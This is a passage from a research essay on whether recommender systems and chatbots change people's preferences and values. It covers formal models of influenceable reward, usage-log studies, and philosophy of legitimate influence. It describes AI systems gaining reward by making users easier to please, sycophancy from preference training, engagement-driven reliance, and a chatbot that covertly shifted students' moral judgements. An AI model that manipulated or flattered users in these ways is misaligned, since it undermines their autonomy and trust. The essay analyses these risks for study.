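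Another weakness is that the estimates depend on an assumed rule for how users choose. They stayed fairly accurate when the researchers used a somewhat wrong rule, but got worse as the rule became more wrong. Even with the right rule, different preferences can produce the same clicks.

The training data were unusually helpful too. Half came from a recommender that showed a random mix of content 80% of the time, which made it much easier to learn how random recommendations affect people. Real platforms have little reason to run such feeds. KuaiRand, a public dataset from a Chinese video app, contains some random recommendations, and *When Category Means Move* (2026) analyses 893,793 of them. But the app inserted those videos into ordinary lists and gave no separate group of users a random feed, so researchers can't use the data to observe directly how tastes develop after weeks of random recommendations.

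Even with perfect data, researchers would have to choose a baseline, and that choice is a value judgement. A random feed reflects whatever people upload. If most uploads are gossip, Irene's "natural" preferences will drift towards gossip. If she would have drifted into gambling videos, the penalty will discourage the recommender from steering her away from them. Using initial preferences as the baseline can instead discourage new tastes. In an essay on recommendation algorithms, Knight imagines one controlling music discovery in 1978. It tries early hip-hop on disco and funk fans, gets little engagement and drops it, although listeners needed several encounters to start liking the new sound. A penalty for leaving initial preferences would make that outcome more likely. Initial preferences may also be hard to measure, because, as *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) warns, answers from one session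 may not reflect anything stable.

### Studies with real users

Later studies have tested parts of this approach on real people. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) used a randomised experiment at Netflix to check a model of how recommendations affect viewing. For five weeks, each of eight groups of about a million users saw more of one category, such as unscripted shows, and less of everything else. This experiment is a much better check on a model of choice than a simulation, but it measured what people watched while the recommendations were different, not whether their tastes had changed afterwards.

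*Exploring the longitudinal effects of nudging on users' music genre exploration behavior* (Liang and Willemsen, 2022) came closer to measuring preference change. Spotify users picked a genre to explore with a recommendation tool, and over six weeks their most-played tracks moved somewhat closer to that genre. Because users chose the genre themselves, some of their tastes may already have been shifting toward it.

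Even a lasting change in clicks may come from the recommender rather than the users. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment in which a temporary campaign on a platform changed engagement long after the campaign ended. The evidence suggests that the effect lasted because the recommender had learned from what people did during the campaign and kept showing them different content. A researcher who saw only the clicks might have concluded that the campaign had changed people's tastes.

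Simulated users may also be unreliable over long periods. Ungruh, Bellogín and Pera (2025), in *From Previous Plays to Long-Term Tastes*, compared simulated listening by children with what real children listened to over time, and came to doubt the behavioural assumptions behind such simulations. *Feedback-Driven Gradual Discovery for Expanding Musical Preferences* (2025) describes recent evidence on whether recommenders reinforce people's existing tastes as mixed and inconclusive.

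### When earlier and later preferences disagree

The 2022 penalty weights three sets of preferences without settling which ought to count. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) takes up that question. Researchers usually train an AI system to maximise a fixed reward function, a rule that scores each outcome by how much people want it. In the paper's model, a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, the rule can change.

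The model has five parts: the possible situations in the world, the person's possible states of mind, the actions open to the AI, a scoring rule for each state of mind, and the probability that each action leads to each new situation and state of mind. A state of mind includes anything that affects the person's judgement, such as preferences, beliefs or tiredness. One action can therefore change both Irene's job and how she judges it.

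In one of the paper's examples, Diana is lying tired on the sofa, and an AI personal trainer can either nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. If it nudges her, she is energised by the next step. Otherwise, she stays tired. When tired, she scores being left alone at 10 and a nudge at −100. When energised, she scores being left alone at −100 and a nudge at 100.

If each step is a day and she starts out tired, the totals are:

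| Whose judgement counts | Two days: left alone | Two days: nudged | Three days: left alone | Three days: nudged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diana at the start | **20** | −200 | **30** | −300 |
| Diana on each day | **20** | 0 | 30 | **100** |
| Diana at the end | 20 | **200** | 30 | **300** |

The trainer should leave Diana alone according to her earlier preferences, but nudge her according to her later ones. If each day is judged by her preferences on that day, the trainer should leave her alone if the plan lasts two days and nudge her if it lasts three, because by then the energised days outweigh the first bad one. This last calculation assumes that a point means the same to Diana when she is tired as when she is energised, which philosophers and economists dispute.

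Carroll and colleagues use the same numbers for Bob, whom an AI can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. He hates the idea beforehand but wants more of the theories afterwards. Many people would accept the trainer's nudge but object to what happens to Bob. A formula that uses only the scores has to treat the two cases alike, so any reason for treating them differently has to come from outside the model.

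### Why none of the eight notions works everywhere

Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of what an aligned AI should maximise.

| Notion | Preferences that count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at each moment | The AI gains by making people easier to please |
| Final reward | Those the person has at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
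| Initial reward | Those the person has at the start | The AI may prevent people from changing their minds |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the AI | The AI can't help people improve on how they would have changed anyway |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those at each moment, but the AI must leave their natural course unaltered | The AI may be unable to do anything useful |
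| Myopic reward | Current ones, one step ahead | The AI ignores later harm |
| Privileged reward | One set that somebody has declared correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | All those the person could come to have | Doing nothing may be the only option allowed |

An AI can't raise its score by altering a user's initial or natural preferences, but serving those preferences can still change what the user wants as a side effect. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek has the ambition to be a poet above all else, even though it wouldn't make him happy. Left alone, he would keep the ambition and never act on it. His initial and natural preferences are therefore the same, and an AI that serves either will push him into poetry. Once he is a poet, he can't stand it. Privileged reward has the same flaw if it treats the ambitious Derek's preferences as the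 correct ones.

Limiting a recommender to looking one step ahead doesn't prevent it from influencing users either. A short-sighted system can favor misleading headlines that win clicks now because it doesn't account for the trust they erode later. It can also be hard to tell whether a system is short-sighted. Carroll and colleagues point out that a recommender might choose each video based on how long the whole session is predicted to last. If the company keeps retraining it on the results, it can end up behaving like a system trained for long-term results.

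ParetoUD, where UD stands for "unambiguous desirability", requires every version of the person that could come about to rate the AI's behaviour at least as highly as inaction. Among the policies that pass, the AI picks one that it can't improve for any version without making it worse for another. This works for Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The stuck Taylor, the cook and the teacher would all rate staying stuck as the worst outcome, so the AI may encourage either career. It must do nothing for Diana, because tired Diana objects to every nudge. Irene's chatbot would probably also have to keep quiet about Bristol if the Irene who put her family first would rather have had no advice than advice to go.

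These toy cases, with scores the researchers made up, show that each notion can fail, not that it usually would. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) argues that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction in real situations and that influence is unavoidable. It proposes letting an AI change people within limits, such as limits on how much it sets short-term wants against deeper values and how much people regret the result. Someone would still have to set those limits. If the regret test uses the preferences people end up with, it has the same weakness as final reward, because Bob would not regret the change if the AI had changed him thoroughly enough.

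### From clicks to conversation

The incentive to change people could also arise in chatbots. If a company trained a chatbot to maximise use over months, making Irene reliant on its advice might increase use more than settling her question about Bristol.

Companies commonly train chatbots by asking people to compare replies and rewarding the kind they prefer. People judge a reply after reading it, so a reply that wins them over by flattery scores well. Carroll and colleagues therefore compare this training to final reward, and suggest that it helps explain sycophancy. But if a whole reply counts as one step, the training looks more like myopic reward, because it normally optimizes only the next reply. Training on how users rate long conversations would give a chatbot more opportunity to increase its reward by changing the users.

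The measurement is much harder to transfer to conversations. A feed records what Irene saw and what she passed over, but a conversation has no such list because she could have typed anything. If she asks about the Bristol salary three times, she may have come to care more about money, she may be worried about the rent, or the chatbot may keep bringing it up. Some chatbots occasionally show two replies and ask which is better. This gives her a known set of options, but her choice only shows which reply she likes and doesn't reveal what kind of life she wants.

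Kanwal and Tran suggest inferring preferences from language as well as from behaviour and feedback, but they only sketch a framework. A safer approach would be to have a large group of users repeatedly fill in questionnaires about their values and life goals, and train a model to predict their answers from their conversations. Researchers could then test the model on people whose data was not used to train it. A model that predicts well for users of today's chatbot could still predict poorly for users of a new one that gives a different kind of advice.

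The random baseline doesn't work here either, because random career advice would itself be a strange influence. A model trained on a control group's answers could instead predict how people with Irene's age, job and January scores would have changed on average by July.

Kanwal and Tran's model usefully distinguishes what an AI does from how designers set up the interaction, including how it presents information and asks for input. Weekly reminders about a goal, for instance, belong to the set-up. Researchers could randomly assign the reminders and the style of advice separately to find out which changed what people want.

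## What usage records and follow-up surveys can show

Training a model to predict people's values would take many conversations, which AI companies and their users already have. These chat histories come from people who wanted answers to real questions, and some go back years. But nobody randomly assigned these people to seek advice, so any change in their values may have another cause. The histories also don't include a values questionnaire.

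### Rating conversations for the risk of harm

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from between 12 and 19 December 2025. They used a small AI model to discard conversations with little relevance, such as requests for code, and a larger one to rate the remaining 110,233 for their potential to distort users' beliefs, value judgments and actions.

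Value-judgment distortion means that people come to make judgments that don't reflect their own values. A conversation has the potential for it when the user hands moral judgments, or the question of what matters, over to the AI. Anthropic's summary of the study gives an example close to Irene's, in which someone deciding whether to quit a job starts to put titles or pay above the creative fulfilment they actually value. It also gives the rates:

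| Potential for value-judgment distortion | What the user does | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | Occasionally asks for the AI's opinion on values but keeps the final say | 1 in 70 |
| Moderate | Regularly asks the AI to judge right and wrong, such as whether they are a good person | 1 in 210 |
| Severe | Systematically hands over moral judgment, for instance by trusting only the AI's ethical guidance | 1 in 2,100 |

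About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three kinds of distortion, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

The rate per person could differ greatly from the rate per conversation. If moderate and severe value-judgment cases occurred at random, about 29% of people with 65 conversations would have at least one. If one user in 50 accounted for all of them, the figure would be at most 2%. Anthropic says these patterns mostly involve people who repeatedly seek guidance, which suggests a figure lower than 29%. But Sharma and colleagues analysed each conversation separately and did not follow users.

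They therefore could not observe anyone's later values. Irene might ask the chatbot whether it would be selfish to leave her parents, accept its verdict that evening and forget it by the weekend. The classifier could flag that conversation. It would not flag dozens of balanced conversations about salaries and promotion, even if she gradually came to care more about getting ahead. The ratings mainly measure who makes the judgment, but values could also drift because of the topics people discuss most.

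The researchers also looked for signs that distortion had actually happened, such as a user expressing regret in the same conversation. They found such signs for beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and for actions in 0.018%. Finding none for value judgments is not very reassuring, because people whose values have changed may, like Bob the conspiracy theorist, have no regrets to express.

### How far to trust the ratings and the trend

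Sharma and colleagues compared the classifier's ratings of 50 conversations with one person's ratings, and more than 95% matched to within one level. That is a weak test on a four-level scale, because a classifier that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe".

Rare cases require a stricter check of the classifier. A rate of 1 in 2,100 means about 710 severe cases in the whole sample. The classifier would produce about that many by mistake if it wrongly rated just 0.65% of the 110,233 screened conversations as severe, and a check of fifty conversations is far too small to rule that out. Screening could also have missed severe cases, since in a separate test it discarded about 12% of conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. Sharma and colleagues say their method gives a broad picture rather than precise rates.

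Researchers looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or down, which Anthropic keeps for longer than other conversations. The share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics can't fully explain the increase. But different people may have started giving feedback, or users may have become more willing to discuss their problems. The timing also roughly matches the release of new Claude models.

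A classifier can distort a trend even when it agrees fairly well with people. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) compared seven AI labellers with human ratings of online comments. The labeller that agreed best with people gave the most distorted estimate of how toxicity changed deeper in a thread. Similarly, if people wrote longer messages in 2025 and the classifier tended to rate long conversations as riskier, the measured rate would rise even if nobody handed over more judgments.

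### What donated chat histories add

Cheng and colleagues looked at how people phrase their questions. Irene is using the chatbot as an oracle if she asks "Should I take the Bristol job?", but not if she asks what her options are. Two experts' labels agreed fairly well with the AI judge's (a kappa above 0.65, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, labellers with a kappa of at least 0.6 never reversed the direction of a trend, although they were rating something quite different.

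The 68,000 public prompts are weaker evidence of a trend than their date range suggests, because about 60,000 come from February 2023 to May 2024 and the rest are a snapshot of different users in 2026. In the earlier set, requests to interpret situations and requests to judge right and wrong both grew as a share of personal questions, but only requests for interpretation clearly grew as a share of all prompts.

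The better evidence comes from 52 Americans who had the researchers' tool analyse their ChatGPT or Claude histories and shared the resulting labels. The histories contained 140,834 messages from December 2022 to August 2026. The oracle share rose over time, and its correlation with the date was 0.80. Requests for the AI to make a decision grew, while requests for options shrank. The correlation measures how steadily the share rose but not by how much, so a rise from 40% to 42% could produce the same 0.80 as one from 40% to 70%.

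The mix of people may also have changed. Suppose people who started using chatbots in 2023 always ask 30% of their personal questions in oracle style, and people who started in 2025 always ask 50%. The overall share will rise as the second group joins, even though nobody has changed how they ask. Comparing people with their own earlier messages would solve this problem, but changes in the chatbots could still explain any rise.

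A chatbot that takes sides may teach people to ask for verdicts. Cheng and colleagues reanalysed the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues and found that 5.4% of messages to the sycophantic chatbot and 5.5% of those to the challenging one were oracle-style, compared with 4.4% for the neutral one. With the sycophantic chatbot, the share also grew during the trial.

Before seeing their results, the 52 donors described their own use, and only 12 correctly named the role they used AI for most often. Asking AI to make decisions was the most common role in their histories but only the fourth most common in their reports. After seeing the results, 35 expressed surprise, and one asked, "Am I taking away my own autonomy and giving it to ChatGPT?" When asked for one change they would make, 19 said they would rely less on AI as an oracle, while seven wanted to use AI more. The study didn't check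 whether anyone made the change they named.

Almost all the donors (51 of 52) accepted the analysis as accurate, but their agreement is weak evidence that it was, since most of them had just shown that they didn't know how they used AI. A long trial should collect chat histories because participants can't reliably report how much advice they asked for. The histories still leave out what people did with the answers.

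### Inferring values from what people write

If an AI model could infer values from chat histories, researchers could track thousands of people without giving them questionnaires. Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, tried a small version of this with 20 people in their twenties. Participants were meant to chat with a chatbot for about a month, though the actual periods ranged from 7 to 52 days. The chatbot, Day, behaved like a friend and asked about everyday life. An AI model then used each person's messages to fill in the PVQ-RR as if it were that person.

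The AI's answers matched people's own moderately well on average, but it overestimated how much they valued thinking and acting for themselves and underestimated how much they valued tradition. When participants compared two unlabelled charts of their values, 15 of the 20 preferred the one based on their own answers. Thirteen left the study convinced that AI can understand human values, including at least eight who preferred the chart based on their own answers. People's confidence in such a system is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy.

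The study compared the two sets of scores but didn't test whether the AI could detect a change. If the AI always rates tradition half a point too low, that wouldn't hide a change, because the error cancels when researchers compare July with January. Random error is a bigger problem. If inferred scores correlate at 0.5 with questionnaire scores, an effect of 0.25 standard deviations on the questionnaire shrinks to about 0.125 in the inferred scores. A trial would then need about 1,000 people per group instead of 250, which could still be cheap if people donated their histories.

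The harder problem is that people write about whatever is happening to them. Participants complained that the AI read too much into what they happened to mention. If Irene writes about her mother's operation in January and about staff rotas in July, her inferred values may move from family to achievement even though only her circumstances have changed. A control group that talks about hobbies would make the problem worse, because its messages would differ from the advice group's every month of the trial.

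The advising chatbot can also influence how people describe themselves. Day told one participant that they had become so used to working out what others wanted that they no longer knew their own preferences. Someone who hears this may start describing themselves that way, and an AI that reads their later messages may find a growing wish for independence, whether the person has adopted the value or only the wording. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, people's advice to strangers already shared words with a conversation of ten minutes at most.

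Suppose achievement becomes 0.2 points more important to people in both groups of a trial. The AI that infers values from their messages correctly estimates a rise of 0.2 in the control group, but it estimates 0.5 in the advice group because people there have picked up words like "growth" and "leadership" from the chatbot. Researchers would then report that the advice made achievement 0.3 points more important, when it had no effect. Deleting the chatbot's side of the conversation wouldn't help, because the borrowed words are in the users' own messages.

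Researchers could test for this by giving the PVQ-RR to a random sample from each group. If the gap between inferred and questionnaire scores grows in only one group, they shouldn't use the inferred scores to compare the groups. They could also ask everyone to write about the same question without AI, which would remove the difference in topics but not the borrowed vocabulary. The inferred scores may help identify people or periods to study more closely, but I wouldn't trust them as the main measure of drift.

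### Following people for a year

Surveys avoid some of these problems by asking people directly. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) surveyed 114 of the 149 American adults who had completed a five-week experiment. When the experiment ended in August 2024, they had rated four reasons for using AI: escaping problems, having company, being entertained and getting things done. In August 2025, they answered questions about problematic (compulsive) use.

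All four reasons predicted problematic use. People whose overall motivation was one standard deviation higher in 2024 scored about 0.37 points higher on the five-point scale in 2025. The average score was 1.62, and only seven people scored above the midpoint. The 35 people who didn't take part were younger and more impulsive, and 74% of them had reported a mental health condition, compared with 47% of those who took part. The results may therefore not apply to the people most at risk.

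Suh and colleagues surveyed motivation in 2024 but measured problematic use only in 2025. Some participants may already have had trouble controlling their AI use in 2024, which may be why they gave strong reasons for using it. This would be reverse causation, where the supposed effect is really the cause.

The study's best causal evidence comes from the original experiment, which had assigned some people to use AI for social and emotional purposes for at least ten minutes a day. A year later, this group didn't differ significantly from the other group on any outcome tested, including problematic use and loneliness. With 69 people in one group and 45 in the other, the comparison could easily have missed an effect smaller than half a standard deviation.

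### Cross-lagged models and the problem of a divorce

A cross-lagged model tries to tell the two directions apart by measuring both things at least twice. For AI advice and the importance of achievement, it has two equations:

achievement in July = a × achievement in January + b × AI advice in January + other influences

AI advice in July = c × AI advice in January + d × achievement in January + other influences

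The numbers a and c measure how stable each variable is over time. The number b measures whether people who got more AI advice in January cared more about achievement in July than others with the same initial achievement score. The number d measures whether people who cared more about achievement went on to seek more advice.

Suppose January advice correlates at 0.30 with achievement in both January and July, and January achievement correlates at 0.70 with July achievement. If advice were related to July achievement only through January achievement, the two would correlate at 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21. With all scores in standard deviations, b is (0.30 − 0.21) ÷ (1 − 0.30²), or about 0.10. Suh and colleagues could not calculate this for problematic use because they had no 2024 score for it.

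Even a clear result in both directions can come from something the model leaves out. In the next example, AI advice and how much people value independence have no effect on each other. But by July, everyone whose marriage was failing in January rates independence 0.5 points higher and consults a chatbot three more times a week, while nobody else changes.

| Group in January | Marriage already failing | Average change by July |
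|---|---|---|
| Often asked AI for advice | 40% | Independence +0.20 |
| Seldom asked, but had the same independence scores | 10% | Independence +0.05 |
| Rated independence highly | 30% | +0.9 chats a week |
| Rated it lower, but used AI equally often | 10% | +0.3 chats a week |

Suppose failing marriages cause people both to seek more AI advice and to value independence more, and neither change affects the other. The results of a cross-lagged model would wrongly suggest that advice makes people value independence and that valuing independence makes people seek advice.

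Researchers can ask about divorce and adjust for it, but a marriage may be failing long before anyone reports a separation. With three or more surveys, they can also compare each person's answers with that person's usual ones. This removes the effect of lasting differences, such as upbringing, but not of events that happen between surveys. Such events are common. In the year between Suh and colleagues' surveys, 25 of the 114 participants went from reporting no mental health condition to reporting one, and the surveys could not show why.

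Measurement error can make AI advice appear to change values when it doesn't. Suppose the true correlation between ambition and use of AI advice is 0.30, and nobody's values change. If the achievement score has the PVQ-RR's average reliability of 0.72, adjusting for the January score removes only part of the original difference in ambition. The estimated b is then about 0.08, nearly as large as the 0.10 in the earlier example. Random assignment prevents this false effect.

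## Which kinds of influence on values are legitimate

A randomised trial could show that months of AI advice had made people care more about achievement, but not whether the advice had wronged them. That depends on which kinds of influence are legitimate. Influence is legitimate if the way it changes a person's values is acceptable, regardless of which values result.

Nora Ammann, who writes about AI alignment, discusses legitimate influence on values in her essay series *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, using the examples of three people who come to love jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a concert but suspects that he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening attentively and comes to love the music as much as his friend does. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological techniques and drugs to make its members love the music. Finley has no opinion about jazz, but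 a recommender system starts showing them videos about it, and a few weeks later they are obsessed.

All three now love jazz, but most people would object to what happened to Elsa, accept what happened to Daniel and feel unsure about Finley. Ammann concludes that legitimacy depends on how a change came about, not on whether the new value is good. She borrows the word from political philosophy, where a government's legitimacy depends on its procedures.

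Ammann suggests looking at how far people directed the change in their values themselves, and whether they could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. Daniel could have given up on jazz at any point. Elsa may have gone to her first few cult meetings freely, but the cult then undermined her ability to choose. Finley could have closed the app, but didn't go looking for jazz, and the app's owner makes money by keeping people watching. Ammann thinks legitimacy can come in degrees, so Finley's case can be partly legitimate.

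Ammann calls her account a starting point and wants to try it out on parenting and education, which look like difficult cases. A four-year-old doesn't direct her own upbringing and can't opt out of learning to share. The account also rules out some changes many people would welcome. Ammann accepts that it would forbid pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful, unless people could back out. She thinks giving up on legitimacy would risk something much worse.

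Irene's case is closer to Finley's than to Daniel's. She chose the topics and could have stopped at any time. But she was trying to decide about a job, not to change her priorities, and she could hardly redirect a change she didn't know was happening.

### When advice keeps people the same

Ammann also worries that AI could block legitimate changes in people's values. A society that stopped people from taking up new pursuits would deprive them of an important freedom, even if it never gave anyone a bad value. Ammann draws on John Stuart Mill's defence of free speech to argue that people should protect their ability to change their minds, because they have often been wrong about what matters.

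She adapts her explanation of how this could happen from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's account of value collapse. People notice things that bear on what they value, so once they adopt a measure of it, such as school grades, they mostly notice what the measure covers. Normally, people improve a crude idea of what matters when they come across things it leaves out. A student who thinks only about grades stops noticing curiosity and wisdom, and so never corrects her idea of what matters.

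AI could make this worse by pursuing the measure more effectively than people do. Someone reading job applications may discover halfway through that they want a quality they hadn't thought of, while an AI that scores applications on fixed criteria won't. In another of Ammann's examples, George asks an AI assistant to suggest a hobby. If the assistant picks the best match for the values he already has, he may never try the hobby that would have given him new values.

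Irene's chatbot could also cause value collapse by scoring every job for salary and prospects. She might stop asking whether she would know her neighbours, because that has no score. Researchers could cause it too by showing participants a chart of their values every month, so they should withhold the scores until the study ends.

### Should the earlier or the later person decide?

A simpler test is to ask people afterwards whether they are glad they changed. One advantage is that only someone who has changed has lived with both sets of values. Someone who has stopped drinking or had a child knows things they could not have known before. The test also leaves the judgement to the person whose life it is. The philosophers Gerald Dworkin and Harry Frankfurt developed well-known accounts in which people's motives are their own if they endorse them wholeheartedly.

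Elsa's case is a serious problem for this test. A thorough cult would teach her to love jazz and also to be glad that it had taught her, so her gladness would be a product of the influence being judged. (Final reward, one of the eight notions of what an aligned AI should maximise, has the same flaw.) If she were still glad after a year away from the cult, once she had learned about the drugs, that would be better evidence that the influence was legitimate, although a thorough enough cult could make her gladness permanent too.

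If people judge an influence before it begins, it can't have corrupted their judgement. People often rely on their earlier judgement in ordinary life, for example when they ask a friend to stop them from smoking at a party. But the earlier judgement may be wrong. Someone whose parents taught him to despise foreigners might refuse a friendship with one if he knew it would change his mind. Most people would still think the friendship was a good way for him to change.

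The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that the earlier person may also be unable to judge. Her best-known example is an offer to become a vampire. Vampires say it's wonderful, but no human can know what it is like without becoming one, which also changes what they care about. Having a first child is a more realistic transformative experience. The earlier person doesn't know enough to evaluate the new life, and the later person judges it by the values it produced. Managing a team in Bristol may be a mild version of this for Irene.

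The philosopher Agnes Callard is more optimistic that people can change their values rationally. She describes aspiration as the effort to acquire a value that one can so far only partly grasp. Daniel can't yet enjoy jazz, but he listens because he suspects there is something in it to enjoy, and this reason becomes clearer as he learns. Because he works towards the change throughout, we don't have to judge whether it is rational solely by his old values or solely by his new ones.

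This describes Daniel well, but aspiration can't be necessary for a legitimate change, because people often come to love things they weren't looking for. It isn't sufficient either, because Elsa might have joined the cult hoping to learn to appreciate jazz.

*Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* (Lang, 2025) considers what an AI adviser should do when a person's earlier and present values conflict. An adviser that sticks to the earlier values may hold back a real change, but one that accepts whatever the person now wants may indulge a passing whim or an excuse.

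Lang gives three possible explanations for why a user who once wanted help becoming a vegetarian might now reject the adviser's suggestion to refuse a meat dish. The adviser may have misunderstood her from the start, her values may have changed, or she may still hold the same values and be making excuses. Saying she never cared about this suggests a misunderstanding, while saying she no longer cares suggests a change. Excuses are the hardest to identify because they can sound exactly like a real change of mind.

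Callard distinguishes two kinds of conflict. Some arise only because a person can't have two good things at once, like a hike and a concert on the same day. In others, one value denies that the other should count at all, as when a committed vegetarian is tempted by the taste of meat. Lang suspects excuses only in the second kind. Irene's conflict is of the first kind, since she could have both her family and a promotion if the job were in Leeds.

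Lang wants the adviser to reason with the user, explain its own doubts and ask for more justification when a change is abrupt, large and poorly explained. That seems sensible for sudden changes, but it would miss gradual ones. If each conversation moved Irene's values by a few thousandths of a point, no single change would look suspicious. Asking for justification may also change the answer, because listing reasons for a value can alter how people rate it.

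### Giving reasons and being open about the influence

Another approach is to judge an influence by whether it gave the person reasons or bypassed their reasoning. People can check a reason, weigh it against others and reject it, so an influence that works through reasons also works through their own judgement. This explains why most people object to the cult's drugs but not to a colleague's advice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of Irving, who wants Tonya to change her plans but has failed to persuade her with reasons. He could still charm her, exaggerate the advantages of what he wants or make her feel guilty, and a chatbot could do any of these things to Irene.

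The AI could also influence her using only true and relevant reasons. Suppose that in conversation after conversation it accurately describes the Bristol salary and the chances of promotion, but never mentions that her parents are getting older. Even if she checks everything it tells her, she may not notice the omission.

The "indifference view" in Cardiff University's *Rethinking Manipulation* deals with this case better. On this view, manipulators choose a method because it works, not because they aim to reveal reasons to the other person. Their goal doesn't have to be bad. A chatbot trained only to keep people talking would mention salaries because that had kept people talking, and this would be manipulation even if every sentence were true. The view may be too broad, since an accurate and useful chatbot could also count as manipulative because of its training.

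Many good influences on people's values bypass their reasoning, so bypassing it can't always be wrong. Someone can come to love jazz mainly by listening to it, and people absorb values from friends and places without hearing an argument.

Koralus (2025), in *The philosophic turn for AI agents*, worries that people will either struggle with complex decisions alone or let AI systems steer them by controlling how options appear. Koralus proposes AI that helps people inquire for themselves by asking questions, as Socrates did. But questions can steer people too. "What would you regret not achieving?" and "Who would miss you most?" could lead Irene in opposite directions. Lang doubts that a Socratic adviser could be completely neutral, because something has to determine which questions it asks.

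A less demanding test is whether people know about the influence. If they do, they can discount it, ask someone else or leave. The chatbot in Hong Kong that secretly tried to change students' moral judgements fails this test because it posed as a neutral coach. People can also apply this test without settling what counts as a good reason.

However, disclosure alone isn't enough to make an influence legitimate. A cult could openly announce that it makes people love jazz. Knowing about an influence also doesn't always help people resist it, as the warnings about biased writing assistants showed. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026), a proposed framework for governing human-like AI, adds that people who have gradually handed their judgement over to a system may be entirely satisfied with the arrangement. Their consent is therefore not evidence of autonomy. This also counts against relying on what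 people endorse afterwards.

Sometimes nobody can be open about an influence because nobody knows about it. The company behind Irene's chatbot may not know that the chatbot makes people more ambitious until someone runs a trial.

### Judging the values people end up with

None of these tests depends on what the new values are. Suppose months of free, open and well-argued conversation leave a man believing that his wife should obey him. Something seems to have gone wrong, and the obvious explanation is that the value is bad.

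The literature on adaptive preferences gives another reason to look at the outcome. Jon Elster discusses the fable of the fox that can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum apply a similar idea to poverty and oppression. People who have never had a chance at an education or a say in politics may stop wanting these things and say they are content. This can happen without manipulation, and they may sincerely endorse their lives. Nussbaum proposes judging people's situations by a list of things that everyone should be able to do and be.

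Such lists can be paternalistic, because outsiders may dismiss poor people's considered choices as symptoms of poverty. Adapting to limits is also often sensible. A 50-year-old who stops wanting to be a concert pianist has probably not been wronged.

Suppose a bank refuses Irene a loan to buy a pharmacy, and a chatbot helps her accept working for someone else. If her business plan was poor, this is good advice. If the bank treats women's applications less favourably, the chatbot has helped her adapt to an injustice she might have challenged. The conversation could be identical in both cases, so nobody could tell them apart from the transcript alone.

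In *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas* (2025), a reply to Lang, Matthieu Queloz similarly worries that personalised advisers may turn structural injustices into problems of individual aspiration, and so help to keep unfair arrangements in place. Queloz would put preventing domination first, let the public contest the rules that advisers follow, and recognise that some civic burdens can't be made personal. According to Lang's *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors* (2025), the worst danger Queloz has in mind is that someone uses these advisers to manipulate people who have much less power.

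Judging outcomes requires somebody to supply a standard. Ammann points out that when people's values change, so does the standard by which they would judge the change. Researchers who want to call the new values better or worse must use their own standard or somebody else's. This isn't a great obstacle in extreme cases, such as a belief that wives should obey, but it is in Irene's, because reasonable people disagree about how much a career should matter.

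### Can a shift be inauthentic if nobody manipulated anyone?

Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) argue in *Autonomy by Design* that AI can wrong people by changing their values without their noticing. They start from a person's practical identity, the central commitments that shape how someone sees the world, deliberates and acts. To tell whether a new value fits that identity, a person must at least in principle be able to become aware of the change. They worry that small unnoticed shifts add up over many conversations, until people hold values that conflict with their practical identity.

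Experiments show that an AI's influence can persist after people stop using it and can go unnoticed. In one experiment, people who classified medical images with a biased AI kept making more errors in line with its bias when they later worked without it. In another, people wrote about whether social media is good for society with an assistant that favoured one side. Only 10% noticed the bias when it matched their own opinion, and only 30% when it contradicted their opinion. But the first experiment measured errors on only one later task, and the second concerned opinions. Neither measured values, so the claim that unnoticed shifts in values build up over time is still a hypothesis.

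Buijsman and colleagues think such shifts would be harder to repair than lost skills. A doctor who has come to depend on AI can practise without it to regain those skills, but someone whose values have changed may not realise that anything needs repair, and may resist if told so.

*Inauthentic Value Shifts* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2026) replies to a 2025 commentary by Aboodi and describes two criticisms. The first is that inauthentic shifts may matter when they result from manipulation but are not a separate problem. The second is that concern with authenticity and autonomy is peculiar to WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) cultures. The paper maintains that alienation from one's own identity is itself a problem that designers must address.

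Suppose Irene's colleague Meera, whose family makes big decisions together, asks a chatbot about her career, and it treats every question as hers alone to settle. Nobody designed the chatbot to weaken family ties. A year later, it no longer occurs to her to consult her parents, and she hasn't noticed the change. Buijsman and colleagues could say that she has drifted from a central commitment although nobody manipulated her.

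Aboodi could answer that such a change in values is either harmless, like changes that come from living in a new city, or the result of manipulation after all. Some philosophers count carelessness about how one influences people as manipulation, and the company may have been careless. So the first disagreement is partly about how broadly to define manipulation.

Aboodi is right that an unnoticed change isn't necessarily bad. Lang observes that people sometimes notice a gradual shift in their values only when an event draws their attention to it, and counts such shifts as authentic. Buijsman and colleagues can accept this, because they require only that people could become aware of the shift. The test for Meera would be how she reacts when somebody points it out. If she is dismayed, it's hard to see why the absence of a manipulator should make the change acceptable.

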